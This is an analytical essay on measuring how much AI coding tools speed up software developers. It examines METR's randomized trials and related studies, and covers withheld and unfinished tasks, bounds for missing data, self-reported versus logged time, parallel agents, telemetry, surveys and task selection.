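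In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent said they would give up 29% of salary to keep AI tools for one month. METR considers this weak evidence because it used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the salaries, some respondents offered more than their entire wage, and much of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer. The question was also hypothetical, and METR suggests that a better survey would actually take AI away from some respondents for a month.

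### Tasks that never enter the trial

One developer in the late-2025 trial told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Another said his head would explode if he did too much "the old fashioned way".

Suppose a group of developers has work that would take 100 hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 60% for 30 of those hours and by 5% for the other 70, so it saves 18 hours on the first kind of task and 3.5 on the second, or 21.5% overall. If the developers withhold two thirds of the tasks with the large savings, the trial covers 80 hours of work. AI saves 6 + 3.5 = 9.5 of those hours, so the measured saving is about 12%. It would be about 17% if they withheld a third of those tasks, and 5% if they withheld all of them. Adding participants would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 21.5%.

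21.5% may not be the right figure to aim for, since some tasks are on a developer's list only because AI has made them quick. METR's survey report describes a researcher who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Doing that week's work without AI would take 36 + 120 = 156 hours, or 3.9 times as long. But she wouldn't have built the website without AI, and she may not value it much.

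Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) model this choice of tasks in *Formal Uplift*. They distinguish the speed-up on the tasks people did before they had AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work, which lies between the two speed-ups. The survey answers fit this pattern, since respondents reported a median threefold change in speed but only a 1.4-fold to 2-fold change in value.

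If a developer withholds a task that she would have done by hand before AI existed, the trial misses a real time saving. Withholding a task she would never have done by hand instead brings the trial closer to measuring the speed-up on her old work. METR thinks the task lists in both of its trials fall somewhere between the old mix of work and the new one, which makes it hard to say exactly which speed-up the trials measure.

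### Do the missing tasks really gain more?

METR's argument depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI will help with. They judge the overall effect poorly. Those in the first trial forecast a 24% time saving but took 19% longer with AI. They were better at ranking tasks. Becker and colleagues found that the slowdown shrank steadily as the forecast saving rose, and disappeared for tasks with a forecast saving of at least a third. This supports METR's view of the direction of the bias, but only weakly supports a large bias, because even the tasks with the best forecasts showed roughly no effect. However, the models are now much better.

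TFD (2026), a blogger, independently reanalyzed the late-2025 data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. Across the whole sample, AI reduced task time by 6%. The saving was 12% for tasks that developers had expected to take at least an hour longer without AI, and 5% for the rest. In a model that lets the effect vary between developers, the largest estimated saving for any developer was 25%.

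The difference between 12% and 5% is in the direction METR would expect, but it isn't strong evidence. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, partly because it gave a larger difference, and didn't calculate the uncertainty. The threshold also favours long tasks. A 20-hour task with a forecast saving of 5% just meets it, while a 50-minute task that AI could do in 5 minutes does not.

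TFD also made a rough adjustment for the missing data. It assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing, that the missing tasks gain more by the difference between 12% and 5%, and that the missing developers gain as much as the best one observed. This gives a saving of about 20%. TFD says that the adjustment can't truly correct for selection and that it deliberately chose assumptions that favour large savings. The assumptions may still understate the gain on missing tasks, since the tasks developers refused to submit could gain far more than any they did submit.

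The table below shows how the 6% saving on submitted work changes after adding withheld tasks that would take up a given share of all hours if done by hand.

| Share of hours withheld | Overall saving if AI saves 12% on withheld tasks | If it saves 50% | If it saves 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 7% | 15% | 21% |
| 40% | 8% | 24% | 36% |

Withheld tasks hardly change the result if they resemble the submitted tasks with high forecasts, but they change it a great deal if they resemble the one that would take 2 hours with AI instead of 20. METR's survey doesn't show which row applies, because the 30% to 50% is a share of developers and counts someone who withheld one task the same as someone who withheld twenty.

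### Tasks left unfinished

METR considered unfinished tasks a less severe problem in its second trial than refusals and withheld tasks, but a single unfinished task can do more harm than a single withheld one.

Suppose each condition has ten tasks. Five would take one hour by hand and five would take five hours, and AI cuts the time for every task by 20%. If developers finish everything, the average is 2.4 hours with AI and 3 hours without, a time ratio of 0.80. Now suppose they give up on two of the five-hour tasks when AI is disallowed. The remaining eight average 2.5 hours, so the ratio rises to 0.96 and most of the measured benefit disappears. If they give up on three, the ratio is 1.12, and AI seems to slow the work down.

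METR's regression compares tasks with similar forecasts, so it would correct this error if the developers had forecast which tasks would be long. It can't correct for tasks that turn out to be harder than forecast, and people are especially likely to abandon those. In the first trial, 11 of the 24 tasks that developers deliberately dropped had turned out to be harder than forecast.

The bias depends on how long the missing tasks would have taken by hand, not on how much AI would have helped with them. If developers abandon AI-disallowed tasks that AI would have made easy, but those tasks would have taken as long by hand as the others, on average, then neither the AI-disallowed average nor the estimate changes.

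The developer in the late-2025 trial who completed none of his AI-disallowed tasks still contributes times to the AI-allowed average, but there is no data on how fast he works without AI. Excluding his tasks from both conditions largely restores a fair comparison among the remaining developers, but the result then no longer describes people like him.

### Putting limits on the error

When outcomes are missing, we can calculate worst-case bounds on the result by filling in the missing times with the most extreme values possible. In the example with two missing tasks, suppose each could have taken between 0 and 20 hours. The AI-disallowed average then lies between 2 and 6 hours, and the time ratio between 0.40 and 1.20. This range is too wide to be of much use, and it depends on the 20-hour maximum, which is a guess.

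*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) presents a method that doesn't require such a guess. It removes observed outcomes from the condition with more of them until the same share remains in both conditions. In the example, developers finished all of the AI-allowed tasks and 80% of the AI-disallowed ones, so we remove two of the ten AI-allowed tasks.

- Removing the two longest leaves an average of 2.0 hours with AI, against 2.5 without, a ratio of 0.80.
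- Removing the two shortest leaves an average of 2.8 hours with AI, a ratio of 1.12.

The bounds are therefore 0.80 and 1.12. The true ratio is at the lower end because the missing tasks were long. The bounds apply only to tasks that developers would finish in either condition.

Lee used the method to study how Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, affected wages. Researchers can observe wages only for people with jobs, and the programme may change who has a job. In week 90 after random assignment, wages were missing for about 54% of the sample, yet Lee's bounds on the effect were 4.2% and 4.3%. The bounds were this narrow because the method removes only enough data to offset the difference in missing wages between the groups, and nearly the same share was missing in both. At the end of the four-year study, Lee could still reject effects below -3.7% or above 11.2%,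 whereas worst-case bounds ran from -75% to +80%.

An earlier version of the paper, *Trimming for Bounds on Treatment Effects with Missing Outcomes*, calls monotonicity the key assumption. It means that assignment can change whether an outcome is missing in one direction only. In an AI trial, a developer must be someone who would finish with AI every task that she would finish without it. This is usually plausible, but it fails if she sometimes gives up on a task after an agent writes messy code, when she would have finished it by hand. The two conditions could then lose different kinds of task even if their dropout rates were equal.

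*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how quickly the problem can grow. It reports a workplace experiment on ways of working with AI, run during a full-day training event. The groups had similar backgrounds at the start, but on the last exercise 55% of the treatment group produced no document, compared with 37% of the control group. The researchers suspect that a more demanding earlier exercise had left the treatment group tired or frustrated. They applied Lee's bounds, which with such uneven dropout requires discarding 29% of the control group's documents, first from one end of the outcome distribution and then from the other, so the resulting range is unlikely to be narrow.

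Dropout in METR's first trial was much smaller, at about 6% of AI-disallowed tasks and 4% of AI-allowed ones. The method would remove fewer than 2% of the AI-allowed tasks. If log times are roughly normal, with the spread that METR's confidence interval implies, the bounds on the 19% slowdown are 16% and 22%, a small range compared with the uncertainty due to chance.

That calculation leaves out the 24 tasks that developers deliberately dropped, which could matter more. Developers completed 136 AI-allowed and 110 AI-disallowed tasks, and including the unfinished ones brings the totals to 142 and 117. If all 24 dropped tasks had been AI-disallowed, the totals would have been 142 and 141, almost exactly the even split expected from a fair coin. The bounds would then run from a 3% saving to a 46% slowdown. However, a fair coin produces a split as uneven as 136 to 110 about one time in ten, and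 METR found no sign that the AI rule had influenced which tasks developers dropped. Dropout probably didn't cause the slowdown, but the evidence for this is mostly the developers' own reports.

### Getting the missing people and tasks back

METR announced in February 2026 that it was changing its design and listed several options. By mid-November, *Notes*, METR's running list of smaller studies, included no results from a new developer trial.

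**Higher pay** is the most direct remedy, and it would bring back some of the people and tasks lost at $50 an hour. But the cost rises as AI improves. If 100 AI-disallowed tasks would each take 2 hours with AI, and AI saves 20% of the time, doing them by hand takes 250 hours and costs $37,500 at $150 an hour. If AI saves 80%, it takes 1,000 hours and costs $150,000. Some developers may also refuse to work without AI at any rate a research organisation can afford.

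Researchers could instead assign a smaller share of tasks to be done without AI. If only 20% of tasks are AI-disallowed, a developer who submits a task she would hate to do by hand is much less likely to have to do it that way. An unequal split gives less information per task, so the trial needs about 156 tasks to match the precision of 100 split evenly, but only about 31 of them would be done without AI, instead of 50. METR's list doesn't include this option, but it seems worthwhile when the AI-disallowed tasks are the expensive ones that people avoid.

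**Short, intensive trials** may also persuade more people to take part, since giving up AI for a day or a week is easier than doing so on and off for months, but they leave participants little time to learn. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two "focus days" on which industrial robotics developers worked on set tasks. The agent didn't help them complete more tasks, work faster or produce better functionality. Their inexperience with agents was a major reason, and the gap in code quality and readability narrowed between the first day and the second. The result is weak evidence of what the same developers could do after a few months of practice. Short trials are better suited to people who already use the tools every day, but those people are also the most likely to refuse to take part.

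When researchers assign the tasks, participants can't withhold any, although they can still refuse to join or fail to finish. The researchers decide what to leave out instead. Nadgir and colleagues used only papers with specific results to reproduce, code in Python or R, and an estimated computing time under 45 minutes. These criteria are public, while a developer's reasons for withholding a task usually aren't. All five participants were coauthors of the study, which made refusals unlikely but gave them an interest in the outcome. The researchers published detailed session logs so that others could check for such bias.

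As a compromise, researchers can draw tasks at random from everything on a developer's list for the next few weeks, so that the work is still her own but she doesn't choose which parts of it to submit. She could still keep a task off the list. Randomizing developers instead of tasks would remove her reason to do so, but more developers would refuse to take part and the results would be less precise.

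**Recording what is missing** takes little effort and is worth doing whatever else a trial changes. Researchers need to know how many people they approached, how many declined because of the AI rule, and how much time those people think AI saves them. METR reported part of this for its first trial, in which it narrowed 51 developers who filled in an interest form down to about 20. Developers who withhold a task could note the forecast times with and without AI and their reason for leaving it out.

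In the example with 100 hours of work, such a record would show that 20 hours were missing and that developers expected AI to save 60% of that time. The measured saving on the other 80 hours was 12%, so the overall saving would be 21.5% if the forecasts are right and 9.5% if AI saves nothing on the missing tasks. To narrow that range, the researchers could pick a few of the withheld tasks at random, offer much higher pay for them, and randomly assign them to be done with or without AI.

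## How should working time be measured?

METR's trials rely on developers to time their own work. Developers in the first trial could report how long they had worked, but they misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI. They believed AI had sped them up, when the minutes they recorded for each task showed that it had slowed them down.

### Forecasts, logs and judgements afterwards

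Becker and colleagues collected three kinds of figure from each developer, and it is easy to mix them up.

| Self-report | When the developer gives it | What she has to judge | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Before the coin flip, for each task | How long the task will take with AI and without | 24% less time |
| Logged time | When the task is done | How many minutes she has just worked | 19% more time |
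| Retrospective speedup estimate | After the whole study, once | How much AI changed the time her tasks took | 20% less time |

The forecasts averaged about 85 minutes per task with AI and 112 without. For the retrospective estimate, the exit survey asked developers to enter 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, or 0.5 if it had made them half as fast. Becker and colleagues held the exit interviews between one day and about six weeks after each developer's last task.

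Suppose a task takes 119 minutes with AI. If AI slowed it by the average amount, 19%, it would have taken 100 minutes without AI. A developer who thinks AI saved 20% of the time believes it would have taken 149 minutes, since 119 is 80% of 149. Even if she reports the 119 minutes correctly, she can overestimate the time without AI by about half, because she never observed it.

Developers did nearly half of their tasks without AI, but even one who remembered her own logs perfectly could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether AI slowed her down. An estimate of AI's effect from one developer's 15 or so tasks has a standard error of around 0.3 on the log scale, and a 20% saving and a 19% slowdown are only 0.40 apart on that scale.

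That explains the errors of individual developers but not the error in their average, because independent errors would have largely averaged out over 16 people. The average estimate after the study was close to the average forecast before it, so weeks of work had barely changed the developers' minds. The survey asked about the effect of using AI, while the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use it. This difference explains little of the gap between the estimates and the measured effect, because the developers used AI on about five in six of the tasks where they could.

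### Checking the logs against screen recordings

Logged times can be wrong too, but an error biases the time ratio only if it differs between the conditions. If developers forget a tenth of their minutes on every task, the ratio doesn't change. They would have had to inflate their times on AI-allowed tasks by 49% relative to AI-disallowed ones to turn a true saving of 20% into an apparent slowdown of 19%.

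Becker and colleagues checked the logged times against the developers' screen recordings. AI-allowed tasks took 25% longer when measured by the length of the recordings, and 24% longer when measured by the logged times for the same tasks. An error of 49% in the logged times would have been easy to see in this comparison.

The agreement is between two averages, so it doesn't show that each log was accurate. For a separate analysis of how developers spent their time, METR had people label 128 recordings and kept 74. It excluded recordings that showed forbidden AI use, were broken for more than 10% of their length, or differed in length from the logged time by more than 20%. Forbidden use was rare, so most of the 54 excluded recordings must have been broken or mismatched. A mismatch may come from an error in the recording rather than the log, for instance if a developer leaves the recorder running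 over lunch. But if the comparison of 25% with 24% used only recordings that had passed this filter, the filter itself produced some of the agreement.

Recordings also miss some work. Many developers didn't record small changes they made after code review. They logged an average of 15 minutes for that stage on AI-allowed tasks and 9 minutes on AI-disallowed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. For the 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study, METR used the average post-review time for the condition. It also tested two extreme alternatives. It added an hour of post-review work to each unreviewed task in one condition and none in the other, then did the reverse, and still found slowdowns of 14% and 23%.

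### What the recordings showed, and what labelling costs

The 128 recordings total 143 hours, or 29% of the time developers spent on their tasks. Labellers sorted the developers' activity into 27 categories, such as writing code, running tests, writing a prompt and waiting for the AI's output, with a resolution of about 10 seconds. The 74 recordings that METR kept total 84 hours, about 17% of the working time. Labellers took the shorter recordings first, so the labelled ones last a little over an hour on average, while the average task took two hours. The labels may therefore describe long tasks poorly.

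With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI, about 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output, and some writing prompts. They were also idle somewhat more often.

The share of time spent on each activity isn't enough to explain the slowdown. If a developer writes code for 40 minutes of a 100-minute task without AI and 40 minutes of a 119-minute task with AI, the share falls from 40% to 34%, even though the time spent writing code hasn't changed. Minutes per activity are more informative, and Becker and colleagues also report those. But even minutes don't show how much work the AI replaced, since a developer who spends 11 minutes reviewing AI code may have saved 5 or 30 minutes of writing it.

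Labellers have to know programming and the AI tool on the screen. METR paid the usual hourly rates for image labelling, checked one submission in ten and offered a $250 bonus for accurate work. If a labeller costs $50 an hour and needs an hour for each hour of video, labelling all of the roughly 490 hours in the trial would cost about $25,000, a third of what METR paid the developers for those hours. An AI model could probably do most of the labelling now, with people checking a sample.

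Asking developers at random moments what they are doing would be even cheaper. One prompt per working hour would have produced about 490 answers in METR's first trial, enough to estimate the share of time spent on an activity to within about 3 percentage points if that share was 10%. But the prompts would interrupt developers, and researchers couldn't use the answers to verify logged times or detect forbidden AI use, as they can with recordings.

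METR told the developers to log only active time. It isn't obvious whether that includes time spent waiting for an AI to finish. One developer said he spent that time on Twitter. Counting it makes little difference when waiting is 4% of working time, but can determine the result when an agent works alone for an hour.

### Parallel agents

Attention time is the number of minutes a person actively spends on a task, and elapsed time is the number of minutes from its start to its finish. The two are the same when someone works straight through a task by hand. They differ when an agent does part of the work, and they differ more when several agents run at once.

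Suppose two tasks would take 120 minutes each without AI. With an agent, each takes 15 minutes to explain, 60 minutes for the agent to do alone, and 15 minutes to check. The developer explains the first task to one agent, then explains the second task to another agent while the first one works. She starts checking the first result at minute 75 and the second at minute 90, and finishes both tasks at minute 105.

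| Measure | Without AI | With agents | Saving | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention time | 240 min | 60 min | 75% | How much of the developer's effort do the tasks use up? |
| Elapsed time, summed over tasks | 240 min | 180 min | 25% | How long does a single task take once she starts it? |
| Time to finish both | 240 min | 105 min | 56% | How soon is this list of work done? |

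A user waiting for a bug to be fixed cares about the elapsed time of that one task. For a company that wants to know how much more its developers can produce, summed elapsed time is misleading, because it double-counts the 75 minutes when both tasks were under way. Attention time can overstate the saving. The developer has 45 free minutes while the agents work, and the 75% saving is real only if she does something useful with them. Otherwise, 56% is the better figure.

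The saving also depends on how many tasks she runs at once. In this example, a batch of n tasks takes 90 + 15(n − 1) minutes, for n up to 5.

| Tasks at once | Time to finish the batch | Minutes per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 min | 90 | 25% |
| 2 | 105 min | 52.5 | 56% |
| 3 | 120 min | 40 | 67% |
| 5 | 150 min | 30 | 75% |

At five tasks she has no free minutes left, so more agents wouldn't help. The agent performs equally well in every row. A trial that made people finish each task before starting the next would find a 25% time saving, even if they save two thirds of their time in normal work.

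Some people can realistically run three AI sessions at once. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft Research who regularly run several coding agents in parallel. By their own estimates, they spent 45% of their coding time running agents in parallel, 49% with a single AI session and 6% without AI. Eight of the 14 usually had three sessions open, and the typical reason for starting another was to fill the time spent waiting for the first. The study recruited people for their experience with parallel agents, and half of them were PhD interns, so most developers probably work this way less often.

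The example leaves out the difficulty of keeping track of agents. People in the interviews overlooked agents that had stalled or needed an answer, and forgot which session was doing what. If a developer notices a finished agent 20 minutes late, the elapsed time grows by 20 minutes and the attention time doesn't change. If she then needs 5 minutes to remember the task, both grow by 5 minutes. In a second study, Long and colleagues gave 16 developers short coding tasks with and without a tool for planning and monitoring parallel agents, and the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate with it. They had coding agents in both conditions, so the difference came from better supervision alone.

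Parallel work also makes time logs less reliable. Some developers in METR's late-2025 trial found it hard to say how long an AI-allowed task had taken because they often did something unrelated while the agent worked, so METR distrusts their time records. For example, one developer might log 30 minutes for a task, while another logs 90 for the same work by including the time the agent worked alone. If the task takes 120 minutes without AI, the ratio of time with AI to time without it is 0.25 for the first developer and 0.75 for the second.

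The other work may even be an AI-disallowed task from the same trial. Suppose the developer explains a task to an agent, works by hand on an AI-disallowed task for an hour, spends 15 minutes checking the agent's result, and then finishes the AI-disallowed task. The AI-disallowed task still takes 120 minutes of attention, but 135 minutes pass between its start and its finish. If she logs elapsed time, the interruption makes work without AI look slower than it is.

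METR (2026) tried to measure attention time without self-reports, using 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with Claude Code in January 2026. The analysis counted every ten-minute window in which a person typed at least one message. A window counted only once even if the person messaged several agents, which avoids double-counting. The measure is coarse, however. It counts a full hour for a developer who types one line every ten minutes and otherwise does something else, and it misses most of a half hour spent silently reading an agent's code.

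Developers in METR's first trial were free to work on several tasks at once, and some did, but they mostly used tools that needed their attention every few minutes. METR nevertheless suggests that the trial may have understated what AI can do because developers worked on one task at a time, and that future trials should allow for parallel work.

The easiest way to handle parallel work is to avoid dividing minutes between tasks. A trial that randomizes whole weeks, as described earlier, only has to record the total hours each developer works and the tasks she finishes. Her forecasts of how long each task would take by hand are used only to weight the tasks by size. Suppose a developer works 20 hours in each of two weeks and finishes tasks forecast to take 40 hours in the week with AI and 22 hours in the week without it. She needed 0.50 hours per forecast hour with AI and 0.91 without, so the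 time ratio is 0.55.

### Telemetry and diaries

Software can also record working time automatically, a method known as telemetry. It worked well in Google's trial, where every engineer did the same task and the company's systems measured the minutes spent on it. It works less well for everyday work, because the software doesn't record which task a person is working on or whether she is making progress.

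*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) combined telemetry with daily diaries in a three-week trial of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft. The researchers invited 10,000 randomly chosen engineers, and 228 eligible ones agreed to take part. Existing Copilot users kept it, and the others were randomly assigned to start using it or to go without. Only 106 people filled in at least one diary and the final survey and also kept to their condition. They included 42 existing users, 35 new users and 29 people without Copilot.

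The telemetry covered the six weeks before the trial and the three weeks of the trial. Butler and colleagues compared the change in each group and found no significant difference on any of six measures. Relative to the group without Copilot, the Copilot group's development time fell by an estimated 21 minutes (p = 0.6) and its number of pull requests rose by 0.1 (p = 0.9). Even a precise figure would have been hard to interpret, because a developer who spends fewer minutes in her editor may be coding faster, sitting in more meetings or getting less done.

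The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. A quarter of the Copilot group said they had never used generative AI during the three weeks, and a quarter of the other group said they had tried it. The share using AI thus differed by about 50 percentage points, so a 10% gain from using AI would have appeared as a difference of about 5% between the groups.

Participants submitted 1,235 diaries, about eight per person. They were asked to rate their productivity and energy from 1 to 5, describe their day and say whether they had used AI. They weren't asked for minutes per task, so the diaries can't be used to calculate a time ratio. The diaries did help explain the telemetry, because they showed that many people with Copilot had days with little or no coding when they were in meetings, on call or catching up on email. Diaries that also recorded the minutes spent on each task that day would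 be a useful check on logs that people fill in later.

Opinions of the tools improved a good deal in the group that started using Copilot. Average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and belief that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. As in METR's first trial, people thought well of AI when measurements of their work showed no gain. But METR measured a slowdown, while Butler and colleagues found no clear effect in either direction, so their result is much weaker evidence that people misjudged the tools. People can also like a tool for reasons other than speed.

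Coding agents produce detailed logs, including the number of tokens (small units of text) they process for each person. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, for five weeks. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, she made only about 10% more commits, which are saved changes to the code. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. Some of the extra tokens may have gone to useful work that never becomes code, such as research and planning. Either way, token use is a weak indicator of output, and Agarwal and colleagues advise against using it to measure productivity.

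Counts of finished code come closer to measuring output, but estimating uplift from them requires strong assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. To estimate researchers' total output from this increase, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and applies several standard economic models. All of the models imply that coding agents have at least doubled a researcher's total output, though Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

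### Asking how long the work would have taken

Surveys are the cheapest way to estimate time saved. Most ask people how long their work would have taken without AI, a kind of judgement that developers in METR's first trial got wrong.

Respondents to METR's early-2026 survey estimated how much AI had raised the value of their work, in addition to the threefold gain in speed mentioned earlier. The median estimates were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. The March 2025 estimate is about the same as the speedup that developers in the first trial had forecast for themselves. According to those developers' logs from that period, they worked 0.84 times as fast with AI as without it. The survey covered other people and other kinds of work, so its respondents may have been right, but we can't determine that from a survey.

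Some respondents seem to have exaggerated their gains. METR looked closely at seven who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other subgroup, perhaps because they knew how wrong people had been in the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been the most likely to do so.

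It would be a mistake to correct surveys of perceived gains by subtracting 39 percentage points, the amount by which developers in an early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their speed. METR knows of no other study that has compared perceived and measured gains for the same people on the same measure. Nobody has shown that the error is the same for other tools or for people with another year of practice.

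Even an accurate answer can overstate the benefit of AI if AI has changed the mix of tasks, as in the earlier case of the researcher's website. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who used to write four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time for a pull request, so she could now do the same work in six hours, which makes her 33% faster. Instead, she keeps working eight hours and writes four documents and eight pull requests. Without AI that would have taken 12 hours, so she accurately reports being 50% faster, though the value of her work has probably risen by less. If AI made pull requests five times as fast, the two figures would be 67% and 200%.

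Researchers can also have an AI model estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. In METR's study of Claude Code transcripts, GPT-5 read a shortened version of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work that succeeded. Dividing this estimate by the attention time gave savings factors between about 1.5 and 13 for the seven staff members. The person with the highest factor had more than two main agents running at once on average, and the others had between 1.05 and 1.52.

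METR treats these factors as soft upper bounds. The model's time estimates typically differed from 34 staff estimates by a factor of two or three, and were usually longer. When several staff members estimated their own speedup over a few days, all of their estimates were lower than the model's. Since people may overestimate the time AI saves them, a method that gives even larger savings deserves some suspicion. The sessions also included work that nobody would have done by hand. One person said this was true of 3.5 of 8 pull requests, which made up about 47% of the estimated time.

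Epoch AI, a research group, uses a similar method to estimate how long merged pull requests would have taken a person working without AI. It checked 20 of them by rerunning the model with more reasoning, which changed the median estimate by 10% and moved only one pull request into a different size category. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but they could still be systematically wrong. METR's trials offer a better test because developers logged their actual time on AI-disallowed tasks. Researchers could have the model estimate those times from the finished code and compare its estimates with the logs.

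Some tasks may be infeasible without AI, so there is no unaided time to estimate. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how a team built an AI model with the help of agents, and analyses 769 task records from 56 participants. The participants rated about a third of the completed AI-assisted tasks as infeasible without AI, given the same scope and resources. If they were right, an average speedup over all the tasks can't be calculated, and leaving out the infeasible ones makes AI look less useful than it was. A median can still be calculated, because the infeasible tasks only have to rank above the others. Suppose AI made six tasks 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 times as fast, and three more would have been infeasible without it. The median speedup is 2.5 without the infeasible tasks and 4 with them.

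These ratings are also judgements about work that nobody attempted without AI. Randomly assigning a few such tasks to be done without AI, with a generous time limit, would show how many are infeasible that way.

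## Which tasks should be used, and what counts as finished work?

A time ratio describes particular tasks finished to a particular standard. Researchers can give everyone the same exercise, have participants list their own work before random assignment, or let people work as usual and count what they complete. The four trials below cover all three approaches.

| Trial | Source of the tasks | When the work counted as finished | Result with AI |
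|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One exercise | Code passed 12 automatic tests | 56% less time |
| Paradis and colleagues | One exercise | Code passed all tests | 21% less time |
| Becker and colleagues | Developers' own lists | Developer was satisfied, and usually a reviewer too | 19% more time |
| Cui and colleagues | Whatever came up at work | Developer completed a pull request | 26% more tasks |

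People and tools differed between the trials as well, so the table can't show how much the tasks contributed to the spread.

### One exercise for everyone

In their trial in May and June 2022, Peng and colleagues gave each programmer skeleton code and a description of about 30 lines. The program had to read the text of a web request and return the right file or error code, but it didn't have to handle real network traffic. Participants could read the 12 tests and run them as often as they liked, and the clock stopped at the first version that passed them all. Those without Copilot could still search the web.

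Becker and colleagues object that this task is unlike most software work and that the AI model had probably seen a lot of similar code in training. Basic web servers are a common exercise. The short description also contained all the information needed for the task, whereas developers on large projects rely on years of unwritten knowledge. And because only the tests counted, participants weren't penalized for code that was hard to read or insecure. Peng and colleagues didn't measure code quality and say that AI could have raised or lowered it.

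All of this probably made the time saving larger than it would have been in ordinary work. Google's researchers started from the same exercise but wanted a task closer to their engineers' daily work. They gave each engineer an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines and asked them to add a service that records messages from a fictional product. This meant searching Google's code, writing new code and updating the tests. The engineers knew the company's systems but had never seen these files.

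The engineers with AI took 16% less time on average, or 21% less after adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and previous use of AI. Paradis and colleagues think their time saving is smaller than the one in the Copilot trial mainly because freelancers vary more in experience than Google engineers do. The harder task seems just as plausible an explanation. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since the Copilot trial's estimate of 56% has a confidence interval from 21% to 89%, and the two estimates are only about 1.7 standard errors apart.

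*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, notes that every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect than the 56%. It adds that the effect Cui and colleagues found was roughly half as large, but this compares a 56% reduction in time with a 26% increase in output. A 56% reduction in time is equivalent to a 126% increase in output, about five times what Cui and colleagues found.

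With a set exercise, participants can't withhold tasks, everyone works to the same standard, and the researchers know what a correct answer looks like. It also removes differences in difficulty between tasks, but differences between people remain. At Google, times on the same exercise ranged from 4 to 271 minutes.

A trial with a single exercise also can't show how much the effect of AI varies between tasks. If it varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale, AI might save 47% on one task and nothing on another. Google's estimate has a standard error of 0.14 for the exercise it used, but for tasks in general the standard error would be √(0.14² + 0.4²) = 0.42, and the 95% interval around the time ratio of 0.79 would run from 0.34 to 1.81. Adding engineers could never bring that standard error below 0.4 with only one exercise. If the same 96 engineers had shared ten different exercises,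 each done equally often with and without AI, the interval would run from about 0.55 to 1.14. Ten exercises take longer to write and test than one, but they would narrow the interval more than hundreds of extra participants would.

### Work from the participant's own list

The fixed list in METR's early-2025 trial contained work that developers wanted to do anyway. About half of the tasks weren't yet on the projects' public issue lists, and some came up during the study, but developers described them to METR as completely standard.

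The tasks were shorter than usual, though, because developers had to split larger jobs to fit METR's two-hour limit. One developer said his tasks were the usual ones but "sampled from the small end". The trial also left out parts of a maintainer's job, such as reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. If a developer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week on coding tasks and AI cuts that time by 40%, she saves 6.4 hours, or 16% of her week.

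Splitting a large job into smaller tasks could bias the result in either direction. Someone has to decide how to split it, and METR's developers did this before timing began. Suppose a job takes ten hours without AI, two to work out the design and eight to write four separate pieces of code.

| Effect of AI | Saving measured on the four pieces | Saving on the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 40% off the coding, nothing off the design | 40% | 32% |
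| 20% off the coding, 75% off the design | 20% | 31% |

The trial would overstate AI's benefit in the first row and understate it in the second, although AI saves almost the same share of the whole job in both.

Becker and colleagues note that AI generally does better on well-defined tasks, but so does an expert who knows the code, so they consider the net bias from using such tasks unclear. That was a fair judgement for the tools of early 2025. With agents that can work alone for hours, I expect splitting work into short, clear tasks to understate the time saved, because the developer has to explain and check each piece separately.

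### Familiar code

For roughly the second half of the tasks, METR's developers also rated, before the coin flip, how experienced they were with that type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do from memory.

The developers' comments fit this pattern. One who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code is saved or shared) thought the task would have taken him three more hours without AI. Another said no agent could do better than him in the specialized part of the code he maintained. Developers also pointed out that AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, for example that an odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it.

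Familiarity matters because it shortens the time a task takes without AI. Suppose a repair takes a newcomer 120 minutes without AI and a maintainer 40. With AI, the newcomer needs 60 minutes and the maintainer needs 45, since she still has to explain the problem and check the answer. The ratio of time with AI to time without it is 0.50 for the newcomer and 1.13 for the maintainer, even though the maintainer is faster in both conditions.

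Becker and colleagues call their evidence on familiarity moderate, which seems about right. It comes from half of a small sample, and familiarity was one of 21 possible explanations they examined. Comparisons between trials are inconclusive. Google's engineers saved time on code they had never seen, as one would expect. But in METR's late-2025 trial, the new developers, some of whom worked on small or young projects, saved less time than the returning ones. That difference may be due to chance, and a developer can know a small project very well.

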